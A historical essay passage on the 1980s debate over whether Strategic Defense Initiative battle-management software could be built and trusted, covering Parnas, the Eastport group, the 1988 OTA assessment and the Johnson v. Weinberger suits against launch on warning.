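According to Adams's 1990 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, the software would have had to handle thousands of launches, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys, all within a flight of about 30 minutes. If 2,000 missiles were launched together, it would have had to assign weapons to more than 20 of them every second during the boost phase. By Adams's figures, each missile that got through could then add about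 a hundred objects for the software to handle.

The official estimate for the software was 6 to 10 million lines of code. Adams traces the 10 million figure to the Fletcher study, the Pentagon's 1983 review of missile defense technology, and reports that some analysts later expected more than 40 million. The Fletcher study concluded that the software would be more complex and difficult than any before it.

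The size of SDI's software was, by itself, a weaker objection than it seemed. NORAD's own modernization program, 427M, already had more than 10 million instructions, although an instruction is usually a smaller unit than a line of code. 427M was years late, which was a bad sign for SDI, but its size suggests that SDI's software would be especially difficult less because of its length than because of the conditions under which it would have to work.

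### Parnas and the Pentagon panel

In May 1985 the Pentagon's SDI Organization invited Parnas to join its Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management. He resigned on 28 June and sent eight short essays with his letter. *American Scientist* published them that autumn, and the *Communications of the ACM* reprinted them in December.

Parnas had worked on military software for years. In the *Peace Magazine* interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he said that he had first reviewed a computer design for the US Navy in 1971 and had begun a project in 1978 to rewrite a fighter jet's navigation and weapon delivery software. He insisted in the essays that his conclusions were not political. By the time of the interview he was openly political, calling SDI dangerous because it would lead to more nuclear weapons, and he no longer wanted contracts with the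 American military. He described himself as one of the "voluntarily blind" whose eyes SDI had opened. If that description is accurate, his political opposition grew out of the technical dispute.

In the essays, Parnas also criticized the panel, writing that none of its members had built actual battle management software and that all of them stood to profit if the program continued. Several people had told him privately that the software could not be built but that SDI might still pay for some good research. He thought the Pentagon was a poor judge of research and that the chance of funding good work did not justify continuing to pretend the software could be built.

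Others had raised the software problem before Parnas. Herbert Lin, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had circulated a draft on it in February. Jonathan Jacky published "The 'Star Wars' Defense Won't Compute" in *The Atlantic* in June, and he writes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that he believes it was the first popular article to explain the subject. But Parnas had the standing of a weapons programmer whom the Pentagon had chosen, and his resignation drew wide press coverage.

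### Many states and no continuity

In his most general argument, Parnas explained why software is less reliable than other engineering products. Like Littlewood and Strigini after him, he started from software's lack of continuity. In a continuous system such as an amplifier, a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. If the amplifier works at 10 volts and at 20, and stays within its normal range, an engineer can reasonably expect it to work at 15.

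A digital device has separate states and can jump from one to another, so testing two cases may reveal nothing about the case between them. Parnas did not use this example, but in the corrupted messages of June 1980, a change in a single bit turned a report of no missiles into a report of 200.

Engineers could tolerate such jumps in devices with few states because they could test every state. Computer circuits have a vast number of states, but manufacturers build them from many copies of small parts and can test each kind of part completely. Parnas pointed out that programs have too many states to test and rarely repeat the same structure. A program with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, so ten 32-bit numbers are enough for 2³²⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶. A computer that had tested a billion of them every second since the universe began would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶. Battle management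 software would have had to store the positions and speeds of many thousands of objects.

Programmers can divide a large program into small modules and analyze each one. But the modules interact, and a thousand modules form almost half a million pairs. Parnas thought that surprises came mostly from conditions created by these interactions, which nobody can keep in mind all at once. Mathematical logic can describe discontinuous functions, but with the methods of 1985 the expressions were often harder to understand than the program.

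This argument applies to all software, including the many programs that people use every day without disaster. Parnas explained this by describing programming as "a trial and error craft" in which nobody expects a program to be right the first time. Companies test and correct a program until the rate of new errors falls to a level that managers will accept, and users then learn to avoid the errors that remain. He thought the military software of his day was probably incorrect too, but usable because people had been able to repair it. His case against SDI therefore depended on showing that its software could not go through the same process.

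### Six properties of the proposed system

Parnas described six properties of the battle management system and drew a consequence from each.

| Property | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Nobody could know the characteristics of the targets and decoys before the battle | The programs would rest on assumptions that the enemy could falsify that day, so they would probably contain "subtle but fatal errors" |
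| Nobody could predict which computers, sensors and links would survive | Known ways of keeping a damaged system running would not apply |
| Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions | No knowledgeable person would have much faith in it |
| The battle would be too short for people to intervene or correct programs | Errors that appeared in battle would stay there |
| The computations had strict deadlines, but nobody could predict the load or the computing power available | Nobody could work out a schedule for the worst case, or be confident of meeting the deadlines |
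| Many sensors and weapons would have large programs of their own, which different people would keep changing | The whole would be larger than any earlier system and harder to change correctly |

Engineers knew how to build systems that keep working after losing some parts. Parnas had seen this succeed only when past experience showed which failures were likely, failures were rare and independent, there was spare capacity, and the system could miss a deadline without lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a Soviet attack. An enemy who chose what to destroy could disable many parts at once, including the backups.

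Programmers of other weapons could learn from errors that appeared in use. They flew by helicopter to Navy ships to make corrections, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam still had debugging notes on their walls. Programmers of military aircraft tested even minor changes on the ground and then in flights that closely imitated battle, yet some errors still appeared only in combat. A missile defense system would probably see combat only once, so its programmers would not have the same chance to correct such errors for later use.

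The argument depends mostly on the two properties about testing and repair. Every large military program has changing parts, and many have strict deadlines, but their programmers can test them, watch them fail and try again. SDI's programmers could have tested individual sensors and weapons against real rockets, and they could have simulated a full attack. But simulations had the limits Borning described, and nobody could have tested the whole system against an enemy trying to defeat it.

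### Why better methods would not be enough

Parnas had himself invented improved methods for writing software. In 1977 the managers of two Navy laboratories asked him to produce a second version of an existing Navy program to show that academic ideas about software would work in practice. They expected the work to take two to four years, but it was still unfinished after eight. Parnas reported that his team had written complete requirements, divided the system into modules, and specified each module precisely. The team had not yet proved that these methods would yield reliable programs that were small and fast enough. The methods reduced errors and the need for testing but did not eliminate either.

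Software engineering methods worked best for people who had built something similar before. To divide a program well, designers must know which decisions are likely to change, and in a new kind of system they overlook some of the hard ones. Nobody had experience with battle management for SDI. Parnas wrote that he understood software engineering as well as anyone he knew, and that he could not build the system even with unlimited resources. He did not expect another 20 years of research to change that.

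Some people hoped for automatic programming, in which engineers would write a specification and a computer would produce the program. Parnas thought little about this was new. In the 1940s, "automatic programming" meant that a programmer typed a short code and the machine punched the right holes in a paper tape. Each later use of the term referred to a programming language somewhat more convenient than the one before. Better languages had helped, but engineers also make mistakes in specifications, and for SDI they lacked the information to write one they could trust.

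Parnas rejected mathematical proof for the same reason, and also because of the general limits that Smith and Borning described. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and a program of 10 million lines would be more than 20,000 times as long. SDI's programs would also have had to give correct answers after an enemy had destroyed some of the machines running them. In 20 years, Parnas had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would survive a hardware failure, and it made "extremely unrealistic assumptions". Borning cited Parnas's essays when discussing both proof and automatic programming.

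### What Parnas claimed

The essays do not always state the conclusion with the same force. In his introduction, Parnas wrote that many computer scientists believed such systems "cannot be built". The essay on the six properties ends with the narrower claim that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded." The press tended to report the broader version. *Statement on SDI* (1985) quotes a report in *Science* that he considered the goal unattainable because of inherent limits on software reliability.

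The two claims are more similar than they appear, because Parnas had included confidence in the goal. He argued that the country could make nuclear weapons obsolete only if it had extremely high confidence that the defense would work when needed. If leaders doubted it, they would keep their own missiles and continue to fear the enemy's. A defense that would work perfectly could therefore still fail to do what Reagan had asked, if leaders did not trust it enough to rely on it.

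This makes Parnas's argument tighter than Borning's in one respect. Parnas could take his standard of reliability from the president's speech, whereas Borning needed a separate moral premise, that a system that could cause nuclear war must meet the highest standard. But Parnas's conclusion holds only for the goal set in that speech. As his opponents soon pointed out, a defense with a more modest purpose might not require as much confidence.

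On 3 December 1985 he repeated the case to a Senate subcommittee. He testified that the software would be vulnerable to "catastrophic failure" whether a central computer ran the defense or many computers shared the work, according to *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) in *The New York Times*. Congress also asked its research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, to study whether anyone could meet SDI's software requirements. In May 1988 the agency reported a significant probability of a catastrophic failure caused by the software, according to a summary by the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that supported SDI and listed the finding among its critics' "incorrect assertions".

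### Lin on specification, integration and repair

Lin's *Software for ballistic missile defense* (1985) replaced the February draft, whose title had asked whether the problem was "insoluble". That December, he reached a wider public with *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* in Scientific American. According to its summary, developing reliable software for such a defense "may be impossible".

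Adams, apparently following Lin's article, shows that the problems would begin with the specification. "Shoot down Soviet missiles" does not specify how the software should recognize a missile as Soviet, or what it should do about a Soviet missile heading for East Germany. Programmers would have to settle such questions years in advance, along with many that nobody had thought to ask. Parnas knew of a real case in Safeguard, an American missile defense of the 1970s that would have used nuclear-armed interceptors. Its designers could not say when the interceptors would explode over Canada because the software ignored the border.

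Another difficulty would come when engineers joined the parts. The Wimex command network carried messages well enough in routine operation, but its performance dropped sharply during one exercise when operators connected more regional centers. Tests of a small system may not show how a large one behaves near its limit.

Correcting errors could take up almost 70 percent of the software's lifetime cost. Programmers often cannot reproduce an error to study it, and each correction has a 5 to 50 percent chance of introducing a new one. If that chance is *p*, removing one original error takes an average of 1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*) corrections, which is 1.05 when *p* is 5 percent and 2 when it is 50 percent. If 10 million lines contained one error per thousand, programmers would have to make between about 10,500 and 20,000 corrections. The process would therefore end, which helps the case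 for SDI, but only if somebody found every error. Errors that only a real attack would reveal would still be in the software when the attack came.

How much testing would be enough is very uncertain. In the *Peace Magazine* article *Star Wars*, Rycroft (1985) attributes an estimate of fifty million debugging runs to James Fletcher, who led the Pentagon's study. If each run simulated a half-hour attack at normal speed, a single test center would need about 2,850 years. Faster computers and many test centers could cut that time enormously, but they would not make the simulated attacks more like a real one.

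Greg Nelson and David Redell wrote about the same subject in "The Star Wars Computer Systems", which the magazine *Abacus* published in winter 1986. Borning listed both their article and Lin's report in his references.

### Missing an attack and imagining one

Borning built his case partly on the NORAD alerts. Parnas did not mention them in any of his eight essays, though "rapid and reliable warning of attack" comes first in his list of tasks. One of his few examples of actual failures was a timing problem that delayed a space shuttle launch.

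Parnas feared that the defense would not stop a real attack, so his argument did not need the false alerts. They are evidence of another danger, that a defense would go into action when there was no attack. Rycroft connected false alerts with missile defense in August 1985, using an early version of Borning's paper. He recounted the four alarming reports of November 1956 and asked what such a coincidence would lead to if computers made the decisions.

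Missing an attack and activating on a false alarm call for different evidence. A defense might face a real attack once or never, so nobody could observe how often it would miss one, but it could act on a false alarm any day. A 1 percent chance of missing the only attack in its history might seem acceptable, but a 1 percent chance of false activation each day would mean three or four a year. Engineers could estimate the rate of false activation by running the software for years with its weapons disconnected and counting how often it would have fired. Parnas's objection that nobody could test the system realistically is therefore much weaker for false activation in peacetime, though it remains as strong for a severe crisis.

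A false activation of SDI's software would have been less dangerous than a mistaken launch of nuclear missiles. If the software had acted on data like those of June 1980, its weapons would have aimed at missiles that did not exist, which by itself need not have killed anyone. It would have been worse if the software had mistaken a peaceful space launch for an attack, or if the interceptors had carried nuclear warheads, as Safeguard's did. Adams notes that SDI's planners also intended some weapons in orbit to destroy Soviet antisatellite weapons. Soviet commanders who saw their spacecraft under fire might well have thought that a war had begun.

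Designers could prevent many false activations by requiring stronger evidence or a human commander's consent before the weapons fired, but either requirement would use up time in the boost phase and let more missiles through. The plans Adams describes assigned "human decisionmaking" to a command center. But in June 1980 officers took two to three minutes to recognize that their displays were wrong, and the boost phase would have been over by then.

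## The case that missile defense software could be good enough

Most of the people who answered Parnas argued that the defense could work despite software errors, or that a different design would need much simpler software. Few claimed that anyone could write millions of lines of battle management software without an error.

### What computer science could rule out

John McCarthy, who had accused SDI's critics of claiming too much authority, made his technical argument in *Computing for SDI* (1985), a set of drafts from July. He argued that nobody knew what the programs would have to do because nobody had yet chosen the sensors or weapons, so the estimate of 10 million instructions was as good or bad as any other. He wrote that many existing programs had parts for emergencies too dangerous to create as a test, and that programmers had ways to make those parts reliable. They could simulate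 conditions harsher than any they expected, and use a computer to check proofs that parts of a program were correct. He added that Soviet decoys would also depend on programs that were hard to debug.

His main example was the software AT&T used when the telephone network changed to electronic switching. He wrote that it had worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. The drafts say this program was about as long as SDI's, roughly 10 million instructions, but *Statement on SDI*, written ten days later, gives its length as close to 50 million lines. McCarthy had apparently not studied the example closely. Telephone switching also tolerates errors well, because an error usually results in a lost call, and engineers can correct it before the next one.

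Parnas had claimed only that nobody could know the software was right, and he defended that claim in letters that Neumann printed. He argued that even the shortest mathematical description of what such software does would be very large, because its behavior is not continuous. Gary Martins, who worked for a software company, told McCarthy that his point about impossibility was beyond reproach "even if rather trivial". Martins said that whether the job was impractical was a separate question that only experience could answer.

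McCarthy was right that no theorem ruled the software out. But his point about unknown requirements also supports Parnas's argument, because the software would have to deal with Soviet decoys, which the Pentagon could never choose, even after it had chosen its own sensors and weapons.

### Systems already in use without a full test

Martin Moore objected to the claim that only a practice nuclear war could test SDI's software. He pointed out that the existing early warning software had never had a full test. Neither had his own software at Cape Canaveral for destroying errant rockets, because a full test would have meant blowing up a missile on purpose. Thousands of people could die if that software failed to destroy a rocket heading for a town, and it could destroy a space shuttle by mistake. Moore thought the risk of failure was acceptably low, though he did not call failure impossible.

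Parnas's list of SDI's special difficulties suggests an answer to the Cape Canaveral example. The computer there dealt with rockets whose designers wanted it to work, and nobody was trying to deceive it. Its programmers could learn from each launch before the next, and could have sacrificed an unmanned rocket to get a realistic test.

Early warning is the closer comparison to missile defense, since NORAD's software had never faced a real attack. The United States relied on that software, but people could overrule it, and they did in 1979 and 1980. Moore's examples therefore support using partly tested software when people can limit what it does on its own. Limiting missile defense software in this way would have been much harder, because the boost phase lasted only a few minutes.

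### Changing the problem to suit the software

The Pentagon panel that Parnas had left was working on a stronger reply. Jim Horning, a computer scientist at Digital Equipment Corporation, spent 13 August 1985 with its members in Marina del Rey, California, and Neumann published his account that month. Horning found that the panel accepted much of Parnas's case, agreeing that existing techniques could not produce the software the Fletcher study had described and that artificial intelligence, automatic programming and program verification together would not change this. The members also knew that they lacked the expertise to solve the problem themselves. But they were not convinced that the problem had to keep its present form, and they were considering a defense designed around its software.

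Some proponents thought battle management might be easier than banking. A bank must keep an exact record of every transaction, but a weapon station that lost its data could rebuild it from new observations within moments. Neighboring stations could monitor one another and restart any that malfunctioned. Another idea was to put the software in orbit five or ten years before the weapons and see how it behaved, though this would not test the functions that mattered most in a battle.

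The panel also treated reliability as something it could trade away. Horning had assumed that SDI software would need to be more reliable than commercial software. He heard the opposite argument, that the system would fight at most once, for a few minutes, and that it "doesn't have to actually work, just be a credible deterrent".

Horning disagreed with the panel about program size and money. In his experience, every tenfold increase in a program's size brought new dominant problems, so success with a million lines of code could not ensure success with ten million. The panel members expected satellite launches alone to cost more than $500 billion, and they believed that a budget that large could overcome any technical obstacle. Horning thought so much money would at first slow software research, because the few first-rate people would have to administer it.

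He would not have taken responsibility for producing the software. But he could not say flatly that no program could control a missile defense in the 1990s, because that depended on how much people demanded of it. He expected designers to sacrifice reliability first, since unreliability is hard to see before a system is in use.

### Loosely coordinated battle groups

The panel, now calling itself the Eastport Study Group, published its proposal in December. In *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the group concluded that the necessary software could be built with technology that could exist within several years, but only if the whole defense was designed to keep the software simple. The contractors whose plans it had reviewed had instead chosen the sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as an addition costing less than 5 percent of the total. The group did not think those plans were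 feasible. "Excessively complex software can not be produced at any cost," it wrote. The Pentagon's SDI Organization agreed that battle management might delay the rest of the system.

The contractors had followed a model in the Fletcher study that gave every sensor and weapon all the information it might need, including a shared file of every object in flight. The Eastport group instead proposed a hierarchy like a military chain of command. At the bottom, a few satellites within several hundred kilometers of one another would form a battle group. They would combine their observations of the missiles below, perhaps every hundredth of a second, then choose targets and fire. Each battle group would send only a condensed report to the next level, where computers would combine the reports of many groups about once a second.

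This arrangement was possible because missiles move slowly compared with radio signals, and because a weapon with a range of about 2,000 kilometers does not immediately need details of missiles beyond that range. Stations that were far apart therefore had more time to coordinate.

Without close coordination, two stations might fire at the same missile. In preliminary simulations of the boost phase, stations that chose targets independently needed only about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated defense. The waste can be small when missiles far outnumber stations. If 100 stations each fire once at random among 1,000 missiles, they will aim at about 95 different ones. With only 100 missiles left, the same stations would aim at about 63 and waste the other 37 shots. The waste therefore depends heavily on the number of targets and how the stations choose among them. The group thought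 simpler software was worth the extra weapons.

It also thought loose coordination would make testing possible. Nobody could stage a full test of American nuclear missiles either, but planners could extrapolate from individual tests because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can expect about 80 hits from 100. Engineers could likewise test one battle group and infer how the rest would perform. They could keep testing after deployment by feeding simulated attacks to stations in orbit.

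Errors would remain, so the group wanted software that could tolerate them. For example, a program could attach a measure of uncertainty to each number. A count of 600 missiles, plus or minus 400, would indicate that the sensors disagreed, while officers could be much more confident in a count of 600 plus or minus 4. The false displays of June 1980 had included no such measure.

Parnas argued that each station would still need nearly all the functions of the whole defense and that the stations would still interact. The Eastport plan gives some support to the first point, because each battle group would have to track missiles, choose targets and control its weapons. Dividing the defense would therefore mostly produce many copies of a difficult program rather than many easy ones.

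Stations can also interact without exchanging messages, in ways that a test of one group alone would not reveal. They would watch the same targets, so debris from one station's hit could confuse another's sensors. If a station failed, its neighbors would face more missiles and might become overloaded.

The Eastport group conceded that the stations would need to coordinate in the midcourse phase, when warheads coast through space, to choose which warheads to attack first so that too many did not descend on one area. Only simulation could test the software for this. It was a significant exception, since by the group's estimates 30 to 40 percent of the orbiting weapons could take part in midcourse, compared with about 10 percent in the boost phase if the launches came from an area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometers.

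Common-cause failure was also a danger, because stations running the same program could all misjudge an unfamiliar decoy, however often each had passed its tests. The group proposed that different companies supply different software, but it also wanted research into whether separate teams made similar errors. Leveson and Knight found that they did in an experiment with 27 versions of a program. The Eastport design would probably have limited the damage from many ordinary faults better than the contractors' plans, but it offered much less protection against errors that all the stations shared.

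### Brooks and the debate at MIT

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a major IBM operating system, was due to discuss the feasibility of SDI's software with Parnas at a London conference on 30 August 1985. The Eastport group used a rule from Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month*, that developers should plan to throw away their first version because they will do so anyway. The group proposed several prototypes, each starting with about 25 person-years of work, which the Pentagon could expand or abandon. But it admitted, much as Horning had, that a full-sized system might bring entirely new problems. It wrote that no formula could predict whether a large software project would succeed, so choosing a design would rest partly on judgment.

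That autumn the two sides debated at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason*, spoke against SDI, and Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen of the Eastport group answered them. Jacky, who attended, reports that the national press covered the debate, and Bowyer (2002) later recommended a clip of it for teaching.

Bowyer reported in *Video Review* that Parnas said SDI would weaken the United States and that it was "absolutely impossible for us to know it would work when needed". Weizenbaum argued that nobody could write the software because nobody could know the system's specifications in advance. Seitz replied that feasibility depended on the design and outlined a hierarchical one. Cohen rebutted parts of Parnas's papers and suggested that the size of the software might become an asset, presumably because many separate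 stations would provide spare capacity.

The speakers were partly discussing different systems. The moderator, Michael Dertouzos, had introduced SDI as needing a "consistent, distributed database", but the Eastport group argued that a defense could do without global consistency. The panel had already conceded to Horning that the Fletcher version was beyond existing techniques, so criticism of that version did not apply to Seitz's proposal. Weizenbaum's objection still applied, because programmers could not know what the enemy would do, however the stations were arranged.

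### The assessment of 1988

The Office of Technology Assessment published *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988) after both sides had made their case. The agency warned of a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure the first, and presumably only, time the defense was used in a real war. "Significant" meant large enough to take seriously, and a catastrophic failure meant a loss of at least 90 percent of the system's performance. The agency also thought there might always be unresolvable questions about the software's dependability, which is close to Parnas's view. It drew the opposite lesson from McCarthy's telephone example, writing that long-distance telephone software had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification.

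The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), which quotes these findings, correctly points out that the agency had not predicted failure. Its reading of "significant" as a statistical term is less convincing, since the agency had given its own plain definition. The paper's main reply to critics is that they assumed a centralized system. By 1989 the Pentagon was studying Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each with its own computer and able to act largely independently.

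If 100 such interceptors each worked 80 percent of the time and failed independently, about 80 would work on average, and the chance of 90 or more failing would be practically zero. A catastrophic failure on that scale would almost certainly need a common cause, such as a shared programming error, a successful decoy or jammed communications. The Heritage Foundation proposed using several communication channels to defeat jamming. It also recommended testing the software with realistic simulated attacks, since a computer would process them the same way as a real attack. But the simulations would include only situations their designers had imagined.

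### How good a defense had to be

Reagan had asked for a defense that would make nuclear weapons obsolete, but a White House pamphlet of January 1985 described the purpose of SDI as "strengthening deterrence". The Eastport group wanted early versions to intercept enough warheads to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed, and did not expect those versions to be nearly perfect. A better system, deployed between 2000 and 2010, might leave no planner reasonably assured of success, and the United States would no longer have to rely only on the threat of retaliation. McCarthy had also written that a defense did not have to be perfect to deter an attack.

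For example, if 2,000 missiles carried ten warheads each and the defense stopped 90 percent of the warheads, 2,000 would still arrive. That would be a disaster for American cities, but a Soviet officer planning to destroy missile silos could no longer be sure which ones would survive.

The two goals require different kinds of confidence. Parnas was still judging SDI by Reagan's goal in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (Parnas, 1986). His argument about trust is much weaker against the Eastport group's goal of deterrence, because the defense only has to leave Soviet planners unsure that it will fail, and even a system that nobody can fully test might do that.

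Even a defense that could work might not be worth building. Soviet leaders might build more missiles to overcome it, while the United States kept its own because it could not trust the defense. *SDI: Two Views of Professional Responsibility* (Cohen and Parnas, 1987) presents opposing arguments, one for building the system on defense grounds and the other for cancelling it as destabilizing. Choosing between them required judging how the Soviet Union would respond, a question that improving the software would not answer.

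## Johnson v. Weinberger and the legal case against launch on warning

On 29 February 1984, Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger in a federal district court in California. He asked the court to declare launch on warning unconstitutional in peacetime, partly because a computer error could trigger a launch.

Johnson was a Londoner. According to the message Neumann published in RISKS in August 1985, he acted because the United States had deployed cruise missiles in his hometown. The first ones in Britain, however, went to Greenham Common, about 50 miles west of London. Johnson filed the complaint without a lawyer, on CPSR's advice and with its endorsement.

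### What Johnson claimed

Johnson defined a "launch-on-warning capability" as any set of procedures that might lead the country to respond to an electronically generated warning by firing non-recoverable nuclear missiles in retaliation before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun.

The term "non-recoverable" excluded bombers, which could turn back. Hostilities also had to be confirmed, so agreement between satellites and radars would not be enough, since both give electronic warnings. In Johnson's view, a president could probably have launched lawfully once the detectors that Ashton Carter described had recorded a nuclear explosion.

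Johnson's definition of launch on warning covered launches ordered personally by a president as well as those decided by machines. Schaefer, by contrast, had written in 1981 that launch on warning would leave the decision entirely to machines.

Johnson also argued that the time to respond was too short for the president or his agents to exercise competent judgment. He claimed that the launch-on-warning capability was therefore "essentially autonomous" and created a substantial probability of accidental nuclear war through computer-related error. In his view, this probability "substantially" surrendered the constitutional powers of Congress to declare war and of the president to command the armed forces.

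The last step is the most unusual, because lawyers normally argue that an official has taken or given away a power, whereas Johnson argued that running a large enough risk of losing a power amounted to giving it away.

A second count relied on the United Nations Charter, which requires members to settle disputes without endangering peace, security and justice. It was probably the weaker claim, because American courts rarely let individuals enforce a treaty unless it takes effect without further legislation. Johnson's lawyer did not mention this claim when she argued his appeal.

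### The false alerts as evidence of injury

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, a concrete injury of his own that the court could remedy. Johnson pleaded that the threat of launch on warning gravely endangered his life and property. To show the danger was real, he attached Hart and Goldwater's report on the false alerts of June 1980.

Johnson's lawyer on appeal, Claudia Brisson, told the judges that the report revealed "thousands of false alerts" every year, and she quoted its count of 3,703 routine conferences. Those conferences were not false alerts, and computer errors did not cause them. She then quoted a more relevant sentence about false information from computers and communications equipment. A judge interrupted to say that it would help him more if she discussed the law.

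The weakness of the 3,703 figure made little difference at this stage. The government had asked the court to dismiss the case before answering the complaint. On such a motion, judges assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decide only whether those claims would give him a legal case, so neither side had to present evidence about the reliability of the warning computers.

Standing was a more serious difficulty. Brisson said the threat of injury was "not only to the plaintiff but to all of us", which was true, but courts are reluctant to hear complaints that everybody shares. She cited *Mottola v. Nixon*, a challenge to the Vietnam War, as a case that judges had agreed to hear. A district court in California had refused to dismiss it, and the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where Judge Trask wrote the opinion in 1972. But the district court had accepted only three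 plaintiffs, all military reservists who might have to serve in Vietnam, and had dismissed a fourth. In *Campen v. Nixon*, also from 1972, the same district court turned away people who sued only as citizens, adding that the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Mottola* left it no choice. Johnson's position was closer to that of these citizens than to that of the reservists, although he could reply that a nuclear war would kill him whether or not he was in the military.

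### The political question doctrine

The district court dismissed the complaint on 18 July 1984 without ruling on any of this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), the judge held that the case raised "political issues" that courts are not competent to decide.

He was applying the political question doctrine, under which judges leave some constitutional disputes to Congress and the president. The Supreme Court set out six tests for such disputes in *Baker v. Carr* in 1962, a case about Tennessee's electoral districts that it decided it could hear. Judges should stay out if the Constitution gives the issue to another branch, if they have no workable legal standard for deciding it, or if they would first have to make a policy choice that is not theirs to make. They should also stay out if a ruling might show disrespect for another branch, upset a political decision that the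 country has to stand by, or embarrass the government by giving it conflicting positions. Meeting one of these tests can be enough to end a case.

In 1984 Judge Edelstein, in New York, had used the doctrine to dismiss a challenge to the deployment of cruise missiles, because he could find no manageable legal standard for judging it. On appeal, in *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan* (1985), the Second Circuit did not suggest that his analysis was wrong.

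The law review article *Anticipating Lamm v. Weinberger II (Romer v. Carlucci)* opens with a warning from a 1984 appeals court opinion that the doctrine is "a tempting refuge from the adjudication of difficult constitutional claims".

Johnson's case did not fit the first test neatly. The Constitution gives both Congress and the president authority over military matters, but Johnson complained that one had taken a power belonging to the other. Courts fairly often decide disputes over the boundary between branches.

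### Could a machine start a war?

Judges Ferguson, Norris and Wiggins heard the appeal in San Francisco on 10 July 1985. The Ninth Circuit's transcript, *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), does not identify which judge is speaking. Somebody has corrected it where the typist apparently misheard, so the quotations may not be exact.

John Penrose, for the government, did not defend launch on warning. He said the issue was whether the policy belonged in court, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the Supreme Court's notorious 1857 ruling on slavery. A judge objected that the issue was constitutional, not political, because only Congress can declare war. Penrose answered that presidents could commit forces to conflicts of limited time and scope without a declaration. Asked whether launching nuclear missiles would be limited, he said that it would be limited in time,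 and the judge replied that it "would be very limited in time for everyone".

One judge then stated Johnson's theory more clearly than Johnson's own lawyer had. The judge reasoned that if a computer would decide whether to strike, with no human involved, then a president who put the system into operation had already decided on nuclear war if certain events beyond anyone's control occurred. That would in effect be a declaration of war, which Congress had not approved. Penrose was not sure that this was Johnson's theory. He added that Congress must have approved the capability because it was paying for it, but the judge did not accept that appropriating money counted as approval.

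Brisson had already explained that approval by Congress would meet only half of the objection, because the president would still be handing his discretion to a computer. When the judge asked whether Congress could then do nothing to make launch on warning lawful, she agreed. The claim about discretion was the part of the legal case that depended most on computers, because it required that no person was really deciding. The claim about Congress would apply to any president who started a nuclear war alone.

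To test the theory, a judge asked whether, if foreign bombers had flown over American soil in 1940, the president would have had to wait for bombs to fall and for Congress to meet before sending up fighters. Penrose said no. The judge then said Johnson's case was different because machines could make mistakes and the country, with only minutes to react, might respond to something that was not an attack. "We'll start the war rather than defend ourselves," he said. He was inclined to accept that part of the complaint at face value.

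Penrose replied that a submarine off Washington could hit the city in three minutes, and perhaps in 90 seconds a year later. The usual estimate for a missile fired from near the coast is about ten minutes. He argued that Johnson's reading of the Constitution would stop Congress and the president from jointly building any response to such an attack. A judge agreed that the ability to respond might be a powerful deterrent, and said that weighing the matter might be beyond his capability, which was a reason to leave it to others.

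Penrose's figures also supported Johnson's case, though nobody in the courtroom seems to have noticed. If a missile could arrive in 90 seconds, an enemy would have more reason to fear a prompt response, but no president would have had time to consider whether to order one.

Near the end, one judge remarked that all machines are fallible, including automobiles. The comparison does not address Borning and Smith's concern, since drivers discover faults through daily use and can usually stop. But it raises a fair difficulty for a court: if every machine can fail, a judge would have to decide how much risk of failure the Constitution allows, without a figure in any legal text.

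The judges also pressed Brisson on what she wanted and what she could prove. She asked only for a declaration, and Johnson did not plan to call military witnesses about their orders, though she thought members of the armed forces might come forward in a later action if he won. She confirmed that he did not object to missiles that only intercepted other missiles, so SDI was outside the case. Her answers wavered on whether a launch-on-warning capability existed. She first said that the complaint alleged it did, then that it was "openly threatened and certainly possible". When a judge suggested that it was still under development, she agreed, then insisted that the equipment and procedures were already in place and said the complaint might need amending to make this clear.

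### The ruling of November 1985

The appeals court upheld the dismissal that November for a different reason. The Los Angeles Times reported that the court found no evidence that the government had officially adopted a launch-on-warning policy, and federal courts may not give "advisory" opinions on hypothetical questions.

Asking for evidence is odd at a stage when judges assume the facts in the complaint are true, so the newspaper may have simplified the opinion. The judges more likely objected that Johnson had never clearly alleged that the policy was in force. His complaint said that people presumed launch on warning to be constitutional and that its execution was threatened and possible, which describes a risk. Brisson's answers in July would not have reassured the judges.

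The ruling made it difficult for anyone else to sue, because officials kept their intentions uncertain as a deterrent and a private citizen could hardly prove an unannounced policy. If the United States ever did launch on warning, the question would no longer be hypothetical, but the courts might not survive the war to rule on it.

By choosing this ground, the court avoided endorsing the district judge's view that launch on warning was a political question. Penrose had conceded at the hearing that judges could decide, in a proper case, whether a president had taken the country into war without a declaration. Johnson could therefore try again with a better complaint.

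### The second suit

He did so in 1986, in case C86-3334. This time he argued that because warning times were short, the decision to launch was in practice delegated to the president's subordinates.

After the change, Johnson no longer needed to show that a computer would fire the missiles by itself, which had been the first suit's most vulnerable claim. Officials had always denied it, and the alerts of 1979 and 1980 seemed to contradict it. Johnson also had better evidence, because Bruce Blair had by then testified to Congress.

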